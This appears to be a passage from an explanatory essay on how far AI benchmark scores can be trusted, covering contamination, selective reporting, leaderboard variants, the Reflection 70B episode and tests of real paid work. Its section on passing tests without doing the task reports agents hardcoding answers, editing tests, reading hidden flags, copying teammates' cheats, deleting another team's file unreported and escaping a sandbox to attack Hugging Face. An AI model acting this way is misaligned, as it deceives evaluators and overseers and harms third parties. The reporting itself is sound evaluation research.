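The best score, 80.3%, is also above this ceiling. It equals 587 tasks, so the model must have passed at least 36 that should have been very hard to pass from the description alone. The excess is smaller than on SWE-bench Verified, and leaks, good guesses and over-strict reviewers could all have contributed to it.

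### Measuring the inflation

The best studies of contamination remove the possible leak and measure how much of the score is left, much as researchers tested LK-99 without copper sulphide.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. They called the new set GSM1k and kept it private. To check that the two sets matched, they showed people four old problems and one new one. People picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new set was no harder.

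Several families of models did worse on the new problems, with accuracy up to 8% lower. Accuracy tended to drop further for models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems, as we would expect if they had memorised some of them. But the best models of the time showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2, a small model whose accuracy fell by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems.

Simple arithmetic helps to explain why the best models had so little to lose. Suppose a model can really solve a share *p* of the tasks and remembers the answers to a share *m*, and that it is equally likely to remember easy and hard ones. Memory only helps with tasks that the model would otherwise fail, so:

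score = *p* + *m*(1 − *p*)

If the model remembers 20% of the answers, the results are:

| Tasks the model can really solve | Score | Points added by memory | Share of the score due to memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 18 | 64% |
| 50% | 60% | 10 | 17% |
| 90% | 92% | 2 | 2% |

The same leak accounts for most of a weak model's score but hardly any of a strong model's. This may be why *BenchChecker* found much larger effects on Multi-SWE-bench, a harder programming benchmark where the leading entries used older models. Removing the contaminated tasks cut scores by up to 55.9%.

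*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of deliberate leaks by training small models from scratch on text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of a test with 5,000 mathematics problems. Up to ten copies barely changed the scores, but about 100 copies raised them close to their maximum. The whole gain disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Training on more clean text also weakened the effect. The largest model had only 344 million weights, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so ten copies might greatly raise a leading model's score.

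*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) used larger models and an especially careful design. Singh wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers and no way to work out which was right, then trained two versions of each model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks. For every task, Singh could compare a version that had seen the answer with one that hadn't, so differences in difficulty between tasks could not affect the result.

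Without the answers, the models scored about 25%, the same as guessing. With them, they scored 3.2 to 10.7 points higher, with an average gain of 6.3 points. Rewording the tasks hardly changed the gain, and after a deeper change to their structure it was still 2.8 to 5.6 points.

The two experiments seem to disagree about whether rewording removes the benefit of a leak, probably because each of Singh's tasks contains a unique code that goes with its answer, and the reworded versions kept the code. A model that remembered the code could still use it to recall the answer. Singh's result is good evidence that leaks can raise scores and that rewording doesn't always prevent this. But we can't correct a real benchmark score by subtracting 3 to 11 points, because ability couldn't help with Singh's tasks and the size of the gain depended on how thoroughly Singh trained the models on the answers.

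*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) has the most relevant figures for current models. It compares scores on 89 tasks from DeepSWE, one of the programming tests in OpenAI's Astra announcement, with scores on versions whose requirements or starting code had been changed slightly. Scores fell by 13.3 points in one comparison and 15.8 in another, or about 12 and 14 tasks. Some of that drop may be due to the changes accidentally making tasks harder, rather than to leaked answers.

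Not every study finds that leaked answers raise scores. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) tested whether AI agents could rediscover published research findings. After adjusting for difficulty, the agents did no better overall on findings published before their training ended than on later ones. But the study had only 40 tasks and wide margins of error, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Research on contamination can have faulty tests too. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) reports that six models lost an average of 7 points when questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, were reworded to refer to things indirectly instead of naming them. But one of the six, DeepSeek-R1, got only 29% of the original questions right, when guessing would give 25%. That is implausibly low for a reasoning model, which suggests a fault in the test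 or the scoring.

### Faults that make scores too low

Landgrebe and Smith cite OpenAI's 59.4% figure as part of their case that SWE-bench Verified overstated what models can do. By itself, the figure suggests that the benchmark understated it, because most of the faults cause correct solutions to fail.

Scoring programs have similar faults. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used one gave a mathematics benchmark's own reference answers a score of only about 70%. After they and the program's developers corrected it, the same answers scored 100%. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that the AI model it used to mark two tests about charts and scientific figures sometimes failed to return a grade in the right format, which lowered the scores.

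A faulty test can make a leaked answer more useful, so these errors don't reliably cancel out the effects of leaks. If the tests require a function name that the description doesn't mention, a programmer who relies on the description will probably fail, while a model that remembers the original solution will pass. OpenAI found evidence of this on SWE-bench Verified.

### Do models still improve on new tests?

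If models mostly recited answers, they should do badly on new tasks, and newer models should do no better on them than older ones. Landgrebe and Smith similarly expect regularly renewed, private tests to show that machines can't cope with material missing from their training text.

The results so far go against them. GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the private games of ARC-AGI-3, even with the standard harness. AI systems have also solved open mathematical problems, which had no known answers to leak. A private test rules out only one of the five routes. The models can't have memorised solutions to games they had never seen, but they may have practised on similar games.

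Newer programming tests also show progress, usually from a lower starting point. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that Fable 5 solved 29.1% of tasks in July under a strict standard that includes code quality, compared with 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (Mercor, 2026) reports a much larger lead for the same model on expert-written tasks.

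Low scores on new tests don't show how inflated scores on older tests were, because the new tasks may be harder. Landgrebe and Smith contrast the first scores on SWE-bench Pro, about 23%, with scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified, though they acknowledge that harder tasks explain some of the gap. Test designers often choose tasks that current models fail, and this selection partly explains the low scores. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), for example, describes a set of programming tasks chosen to be difficult for the leading models.

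Anthropic has also checked whether leaks explained the high scores of its Claude Mythos Preview model. According to a summary of its report, also called *Benchmark Contamination*, the company used filters of varying strictness to remove SWE-bench tasks that showed signs of memorisation. The model kept a substantial lead over earlier ones however strict the filter was. All the models scored slightly higher on reworded questions about charts than on the originals. The company left out another test, MMMU-Pro, because it couldn't estimate the effect of the leaks. Anthropic was checking its own product, but its decision to drop a test makes the check somewhat more credible.

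Private tests make independent checking harder, as Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*. But if anyone can download a test and repeat it, any developer can also train on it. Cold fusion researchers didn't have this problem, because publishing a method in full could only make replication easier. Al-Lawati and colleagues propose releasing the questions only as the numbers that a model computes after reading them, which would let a model answer the questions but not learn them. This is only a proposal, so for now testers have to choose between privacy and openness or keep writing new questions.

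### How much of the progress could leaks explain?

The rise on SWE-bench Pro from 23.3% to 80.3% is a useful case because it is so large. Suppose that models had not improved at all and that memory explained the whole rise. By the formula above, the best model would have to remember the answers to this share of the tasks:

(80.3 − 23.3) ÷ (100 − 23.3) ≈ 74%

That is hard to believe, because OpenAI found few leaks in February and no model that could recite a complete solution. Later models may have seen more leaked answers, though.

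A more realistic estimate uses the largest drop in the November comparison, 15.8 points. If the later SWE-bench Pro score was inflated by that much and the earlier score not at all, the models still improved from 23.3% to 64.5%. Leaks would then explain about 28% of the rise. This estimate is rough because the 15.8 points come from a different benchmark and lax tests may also have raised the scores.

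The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 80.9% in February 2026 to 97% in September, a gain of about 16 points. Researchers have measured score inflation at least that large elsewhere. To reach 97%, the model had to pass most of the faulty tasks. Leaked answers and lucky guesses could explain most of the gain, so it is very weak evidence that models became better at programming during those months.

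Leaks can also exaggerate one model's lead over others. *How good is Mythos?* estimates that Mythos Preview was about three months ahead of the general trend on SWE-bench Pro, but only a month or two ahead on many other good benchmarks. Its author suspects some memorisation on SWE-bench Pro. If that explains the whole difference, memorisation made the model look one or two months more advanced than it was.

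A sceptic can therefore reasonably ignore a lead of a few points on an old public benchmark, and should be especially suspicious when a weak model does well on one. Leaked answers are much less likely to explain large gains that also appear on private and newly written tests.

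## How misleading are selected demonstrations and best scores?

Even a test with no leaked answers can mislead people if they see only the best results. This is a *selection effect*, a distortion caused by reporting or studying cases that are not typical. It can make an AI system look far more reliable than it is, but it is much less likely to make the system appear to have an ability it lacks altogether, unless luck alone could produce the result.

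Developers can select results in several ways:

- They can film many runs and show only one that worked.
- They can let a model try each problem many times and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds.
- They can test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score.

### One attempt or many

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a task each time it tries, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails five times in a row is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance of at least one success is about 83%. If the chance on each attempt is *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

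1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Researchers call success on a single attempt "pass@1" and success on any of *k* attempts "pass@k".

| Chance on each attempt | At least one success in 5 | At least one success in 20 | Success on all 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 64% | Almost 0% |
| 30% | 83% | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 99.999% | Almost 100% | 59% |

A company could truthfully report 83% for a model that gets the task wrong 70% of the time. The last column is the relevant one for someone who needs the model to do the same job correctly every day.

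We can't always calculate a model's score over several attempts from its score on the first. A model that solves 30% of a benchmark's tasks on the first attempt may have a 30% chance of solving each task on any attempt, in which case it will solve about 83% of them within five attempts. Or it may always solve the same 30% and never solve the rest, in which case extra attempts won't help.

Extra attempts are most useful when correct answers are easy to recognise. Formal proofs are easy to check, so success on any attempt is a fair measure of what the system can do. But a lawyer with five draft contracts, only one of which is sound, still has to work out which one to use.

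A video of one success is even weaker evidence of reliability, because a company whose system works 5% of the time needs only about 20 takes to film it working. But the success may still be good evidence that the ability exists. A long program is very unlikely to run correctly by chance, while a small temperature rise in a laboratory could easily be a fluke.

### The Gemini video and the Devin demonstration

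In December 2023 Google launched its Gemini model with a video in which a person drew pictures, moved cups and made hand gestures while Gemini commented aloud, almost without delay. In a note under the video, Google said it had reduced the delays and shortened the replies. It then confirmed to Bloomberg that it had used still images from the footage and typed prompts, so the spoken conversation the video appeared to show never took place.

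In one scene, a hand silently makes the gestures for rock, paper and scissors, and Gemini names the game. Google's blog post showed that the model had received all three pictures together, with a typed hint that it was a game. Gemini could interpret pictures, but the video made it look as if it could follow live events, which is much harder.

In May 2024 Google showed a prototype assistant in a two-part video and said it had filmed each part in a single take. The following year, it gave phone users a version of Gemini that they could talk to while pointing the camera at things. So although the 2023 video was misleading about what Google had at the time, it predicted reasonably well what Google would soon sell.

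The start-up Cognition announced Devin, which it called the first AI software engineer, in March 2024. In one video, Cognition claimed to show Devin earning money by completing a job from Upwork, a website for freelancers. Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, compared the video with the job advertisement. The customer had wanted instructions for running an image-recognition program on a rented server, but Devin had done something else. Some of the errors Devin fixed were in code it had written. Brown did the work in about 36 minutes, while times visible in the video suggested Devin had taken hours.

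Few outsiders could try Devin until it went on general sale that December. In January 2025 three researchers at the AI company Answer.AI reported that it had completed 3 of the 20 tasks they gave it and failed 14, with the other 3 inconclusive. At launch, Cognition had reported that Devin solved 13.86% of a sample of SWE-bench problems, which was a better guide to its performance than the video. Programming agents have improved greatly since then, so neither episode is evidence about the systems of 2026.

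### Private versions on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical formula turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale, a model that scores 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of their contests.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests involving 243 models and found that a few companies had tested many versions privately and could choose which one to publish. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, or 43 counting those on a separate leaderboard for images. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.

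*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested whether choosing the best score could help even without a better model. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which ran the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the error ranges overlap, so the difference is only noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can publish the higher of two noisy scores will benefit from the noise.

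The size of the benefit is harder to establish. Singh and colleagues ran simulations and reported in one passage that testing 10 versions raised the score by about 100 points, but in another that testing 20 raised it by about 50. LMArena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

A rough calculation supports a figure closer to LMArena's. The Cohere copies had error ranges of about plus or minus 20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10. The best of 27 identical models would on average score about two standard errors, or 20 points, too high. A 20-point lead corresponds to winning 53% of votes instead of 50%, a tiny difference in quality that could still move a model up several places in a crowded ranking.

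Larger gains probably require versions that really differ. Two variants of another Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena argues that helping companies find their best version is good. This is reasonable if the company then releases that version, but Meta did not. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place with a version "optimized for conversationality", and users were puzzled because the released version did not seem that good. When LMArena tested the released version, it ranked 32nd.

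The site has since tightened its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy from April 2026, still lets companies test several private versions. But if a company releases one of them, Arena marks that version's score as preliminary until it gets enough new votes. This corrects well for lucky scores, because the new votes played no part in choosing the version. If a company gets an early score for one model and then releases a different one, Arena removes the first model until it can test the public version.

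The policy does not go as far as Singh and colleagues wanted. They had asked the site to publish every score permanently and suggested a limit of three private versions at a time. Outsiders still can't see how many versions a company discarded. Fresh votes also can't resolve Landgrebe and Smith's objection that such votes measure how persuasive an answer is to a typical user, not how well a model does long and important work.

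### Reflection 70B

The closest AI parallel to LK-99 is Reflection 70B, the model whose promised performance Artificial Analysis could not confirm. Matt Shumer, who ran a small company that made AI writing software, announced it on 5 September 2024 as the world's best open-source model. He had further trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to check its answers before showing them. Davison reports in *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices* that Shumer claimed Reflection 70B beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on every benchmark tested and easily outperformed a Llama model almost six times its size.

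Anyone could download the weights, and outside testers quickly got much lower scores. Within two days Shumer blamed a faulty upload. Some users suspected fraud, because the version Shumer's team offered online sometimes produced text suggesting it was Anthropic's Claude. On 10 September, five days after the launch, Shumer apologised for getting ahead of himself. Tom's Guide's *The Reflection 70B model held huge promise for AI* reported that Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, admitted that the advertised scores had not been reproducible.

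A fuller explanation took nearly a month. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) describes how Chaudhary traced inflated scores on some tests, including both mathematics tests, to a bug in the test code, which mishandled replies from an outside service. Chaudhary published the training data and test code along with these corrected scores:

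| Benchmark | Claimed in September | Corrected in October |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.1% | 87.6% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 89.9% | 90.9% |

The bug can't have been the only problem, because the corrected scores are still high, whereas Artificial Analysis had found the model worse than the one it was based on. Perhaps the faulty upload was another. The corrected scores also came from Chaudhary, so they were not independent confirmation. Yuchen Jin, whose company had hosted the model, pointed out that Chaudhary claimed to have reproduced all but two of the original scores, although at least four had changed.

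If Chaudhary's account is right, Shumer's team did obtain the scores it reported, but a bug had inflated some of them. The case would then resemble LK-99, in which the South Korean team measured a real drop in resistance but misinterpreted it. Both claims collapsed quickly because outsiders could get what they needed to test them.

The accusation about Claude was much harder to settle. Chaudhary denied it and said the online version ran on Glaive's own computers. Outsiders could not inspect those computers, and the files he published a month later could not prove what had been running on them in September.

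### Passing the test without doing the task

A score can mislead even if no one selected it. In *grader gaming*, also called reward hacking, an AI system gets a passing score by exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the task. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes how a programming agent can edit the files that contain the tests or write the expected answers directly into its program. For example, a program meant to sort any list might print only the three sorted lists that the tests check for.

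Cheating can inflate scores substantially. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench, a set of computer-hacking exercises in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text. Some models searched the web for published solutions or read the hidden text from the test's own files. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time but passed without cheating only 26.1% of the time, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating.

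Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. The strictest instructions listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. With these instructions, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still got passes by cheating.

Other audits have found much less cheating, though a low detected rate is reassuring only if the method catches most cases. NIST, the US standards agency, detected cheating in only 0.3% of the Cybench records it reviewed, but it was searching old records from tests run for other purposes, and it warned that its method could miss cases. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also treats its figures as lower bounds because the AI model that checks its records for cheating may miss some.

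The conditions of a test also affect how much agents cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% did so even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

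Agents that share their work are not making independent attempts, so one agent's trick can give a whole team false passes. Extra attempts can also make cheating more likely. If an agent has a 5% chance of finding a loophole on each attempt, it has a 23% chance of finding one in at least one of five independent attempts. A tester who counts a task as solved when any attempt passes will then credit the agent with solving it.

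In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses private test items to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a design with 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and five repeats of each variant. A model's rate is its average across the scenarios.

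| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. The error range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, and a model that always cheated in one scenario but never in the other 24 would score 4%. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

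Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes fooling a scorer, but also bad conduct that wouldn't necessarily inflate a benchmark score. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

We therefore can't correct a model's other scores by subtracting its rate in this table. Gemini 3.8 Flash did better than Claude Fable 5.1 on the programming test DeepSWE, and Gray Swan's result is a good reason to check how Gemini passed. But DeepSWE may offer fewer opportunities to cheat, so the result doesn't show that 62.8% of Gemini's passes there were false.

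Some cheating also takes considerable skill. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. Their scores would have been worthless as a measure of the assigned exercises, but the escape was evidence that they could hack.

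### Should people read announcements as advertising?

Some critics say people should treat a developer's announcement as advertising. A new model is expensive to build, and its launch has to attract customers and investors. The developer also chooses which test results to report, the conditions the tests are run under, and the headline.

An announcement can mislead in this way even if everything in it is true. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview turned bugs in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 72% of trials, compared with 1% for an earlier model. But the test version of Firefox lacked some important defences, and nearly all the successes relied on the same two bugs, which Firefox's developers had already fixed. When Anthropic removed those bugs, the rate of full success fell to 4.4%. A reader who saw only the 72% figure would have greatly overestimated the threat to an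 up-to-date browser.

The critics are right about the incentives, but advertising can still be accurate. Anthropic published the 4.4% figure even though it weakened the company's own headline, which advertisers seldom do. Epoch AI's comparison of eight models found no significant exaggeration.

Defenders of the developers reply that anyone can test a released product within days. Outsiders tested Reflection 70B this way, and users of Llama 4 Maverick soon noticed that it performed worse than its ranking suggested. Customers are likely to catch a company that exaggerates what its product can do, so companies have a strong reason to be careful.

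This reply works only for products that people can use. Devin went on general sale nine months after its demonstration, and outsiders waited four months for o3 and then got a different version. Outsiders may never get to test a model that a company keeps for internal use.

Once a product is released, customers can measure how often it succeeds on their own tasks. They still can't see how many failed takes, extra attempts or rejected versions came before the published result unless the developer discloses those numbers.

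## Do high test scores carry over to real work?

High test scores only partly carry over to real work. Software maintainers who reviewed AI-written code that had passed a standard test would have rejected roughly half of it. But on a set of real freelance projects, the share that the best AI system could complete to a professional standard rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026.

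### Why tests are cleaner than work

*Construct validity* is how well a test measures what its makers say it measures. A written exam on the rules of the road is a valid test of whether people know the rules, but it can be a poor test of whether they can drive, even if nobody cheats and every examiner would give the same mark. The early tests of LK-99 had this problem, because the drop in resistance was real but was not valid evidence of superconductivity.

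Tests of AI systems usually differ from jobs in several ways:

- The instructions are complete. A typical task comes with all the information needed to do it and little else, whereas an employee has to find out what the client wants and which files matter.
- The system gets one attempt. It receives a single request and hands in a single result. An employee can ask questions, show someone a draft and correct it.
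- A program often does the scoring. It can check whether code runs, but it can't easily judge whether another programmer will understand that code next year.
- There are no colleagues and there is no company. The system doesn't need to know about office policies, earlier decisions or what the boss is worried about.

Most of these differences make tests easier than work, but allowing only one attempt can make them harder. People would also do worse if they could not ask questions or revise a draft.

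### Would maintainers accept the code?

In March 2026 METR published a study that compared scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, with the judgement of people who do the job. The benchmark uses automatic tests to decide whether a model's code passes. In practice, a project's maintainers decide whether to merge a change, or add it to the project's official code.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review 296 code changes written by five AI models. Most of the changes had passed the automatic tests, and together they covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers worked on GitHub, where they normally review code, and METR didn't tell them who had written each change. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which programmers usually have to supply with their code, so the review was lenient in that respect.

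The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only about 68% of them. On average they rated the human changes as 90% of the way to acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably about details on which maintainers disagree.

METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%. If maintainers would merge a model's solutions to 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is:

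34 ÷ 68 = 50%

In that case, the model did half as well as the human programmers did with the same reviewers. The automatic scores needed no adjustment because all the human changes passed the automatic tests.

After this adjustment, the merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps together imply the averages. If *a* is the automatic score and *m* is the unadjusted merge rate, then:

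- *a* − *m* = 34.9
- *a* − *m*/0.68 = 24.2

On these tasks, the automatic score is about 58%, while the merge rate is about 23% before adjustment and about 33% after. The share of usable solutions is therefore well below the automatic score.

The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. By the usual formula, the true figure could be from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error ranges don't account for this. There would still be a gap at either extreme, of about 16 points at one and 30 at the other.

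The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest changes, so the difference may partly reflect how strict that person was.

### Why the maintainers said no

Some of the rejected changes passed the tests but failed to fix the reported problem or broke something else. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. An experienced programmer can often tidy up clumsy code quickly but may have to start again if the solution is wrong.

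The newer models had improved more by this measure than by merge rate. Claude Opus 4 had barely more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only about code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was considerably worse than the Claude models.

METR thinks that better instructions would solve many of the problems, and it doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The study compared the models' first drafts with finished human-written changes that the projects had already merged. Human programmers normally revise their work after a review, but the models had no chance to do so.

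The study is also limited to part of one benchmark and one harness. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in autumn 2025, and later models might do better. The maintainers couldn't run their usual automatic checks. They may also have recognised some of the old human changes, which would make the 68% too high and the adjusted AI scores too low.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any change that had failed the automatic tests. It checked this on changes to 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid solution. This supports the assumption, but METR didn't pick the 27 tasks at random, and OpenAI's audit found many more tasks with overly strict tests. Such tests would mean that the real gap is somewhat smaller than the one METR measured.

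The study provides little evidence on whether the gap is growing. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automatic scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference.

### Real freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) avoids some of these problems by using work that professionals had done for money. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, built it with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) hired 358 freelancers through the website Upwork and bought samples of their past work. They kept 240 projects in 23 categories, including animation, architecture, music, product design and data analysis.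 The projects took the professionals a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200, though a few cost more than $10,000.

An AI agent gets the same written brief and files that the freelancer had. Three human judges then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good. The headline score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects that pass.

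The best of the first agents, a commercial product called Manus, passed only 2.5% of the projects, or about six. One common fault was unfinished work, such as a video that ran for 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes. In other cases, a house looked different from one picture to the next. Agents did better at sound effects, logos, report writing and charts for websites.

Since then the best score has risen quickly:

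| Date | Best system | Score | Projects passed, out of 240 | Who reported the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | about 38 | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | about 99 | Anthropic |

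The two organisations first announced the July score as 16.1%. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese technology report, US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. Even if Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22, it would have scored 14.6%, well above any earlier model's score.

The November score comes from the results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which doesn't name the judges. Scale AI runs the human judging for the index and accepts requests to evaluate models, so it may have judged this one. Until that is clear, the 41.3% has less independent support than the earlier scores. Chance can't explain the score, though, because the margin of error with 240 projects is about 6 points either way and the next best model in the table scored 21.3%.

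That model was Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was close behind at 20.8%. Fable 5.2's predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%. So the 41.3% score is an outlier, and several other leading models could do about a fifth of the projects.

### How much did better harnesses help?

The agents tested in 2025 worked under poor conditions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, reports that the first agents had one hour for projects that took people 29 hours on average, and that their computers came with little of the relevant software. GPT-5's score also depended on the harness. It passed on 1.7% of projects when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it operated a screen and mouse, a difference of two projects.

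By July 2026 the testers had greatly changed how they ran the agents. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a harness that gave agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a powerful graphics processor when they needed one. The testers also added a second agent to inspect each piece of work as a demanding client would. The first agent revised the work until the critic approved it or the project reached its spending limit. That limit was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which cost more for the same amount of text. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the earlier limit as $30.

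The leaderboard doesn't list any model in both the old and the new harness, so we can't separate the effect of the model from that of the harness exactly. But Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% in the new harness, and its predecessor Opus 4.6 scored 4.2% in an older one. If Opus 4.8 was at least as capable as Opus 4.6, the new harness added no more than about 4 points for a model of that kind. Fable 5 scored 15.8%, which is 7.5 points more than Opus 4.8, with the same tools but a larger budget. Much of the rise to 15.8% therefore seems to come from the model, unless Fable 5 was unusually good at using the new harness.

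The model is an even more likely explanation for the rise from 17.9% to 41.3%, if Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 in the same way. Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at "high effort", which was not its highest setting.

Improvements in the harness are also real progress for customers, who can use the same tools. The gain is misleading only if someone credits all of it to the model.

### Can anyone trust the judges?

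Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a project passed. This is weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks, because nearly all the work failed. Two judges who each approved 3% of projects at random, without opening the files, would agree about 94% of the time:

0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 0.94

A more informative figure from the paper is that judges agreed 56.9% of the time when they compared work by two AI agents and could choose either one or a tie. Guessing would give 33%. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on passes and failures to decline as AI work becomes more complex.

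Replacing the human judges with an AI system made the scores much less accurate. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and adjusted it until its average score for four older models matched the human judges' average. It then gave GPT-5.5 17.9% and Opus 4.8 18.8%, while people had given them 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and a judge had to open the 3D file to see that the actual model was crude and misshapen.

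The automatic judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. This fits Hardt's argument that a benchmark can rank models well even when its scores are wrong. But a business deciding whether to hire a designer needs to know how often the models actually succeed.

Another weakness is that the human judges compare each AI result with work that one professional had already sold, which counts as 100% by definition. A second freelancer with the same brief would sometimes produce something worse, so 100% shouldn't be treated as a typical professional's score. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of human code. If freelancers matched one another's work at a similar rate, an automation rate of 41.3% would be about 61% of the human level, though the real rate could be higher or lower.

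### Other tests of paid work

Brand and Burnham compared the RLI with two other tests in February 2026:

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | OpenAI | Mercor |
| Tasks | 240 past freelance projects | 1,320 tasks that experts wrote, from 44 occupations | 480 tasks that experts wrote, from banking, consulting and law |
| Typical output | Pictures, video, audio, 3D models | Documents and spreadsheets | Short written answers |
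| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Information supplied | What the task needs | What the task needs | Much more than the task needs |
| Who decides | Human experts | Human experts | An AI model with a checklist |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

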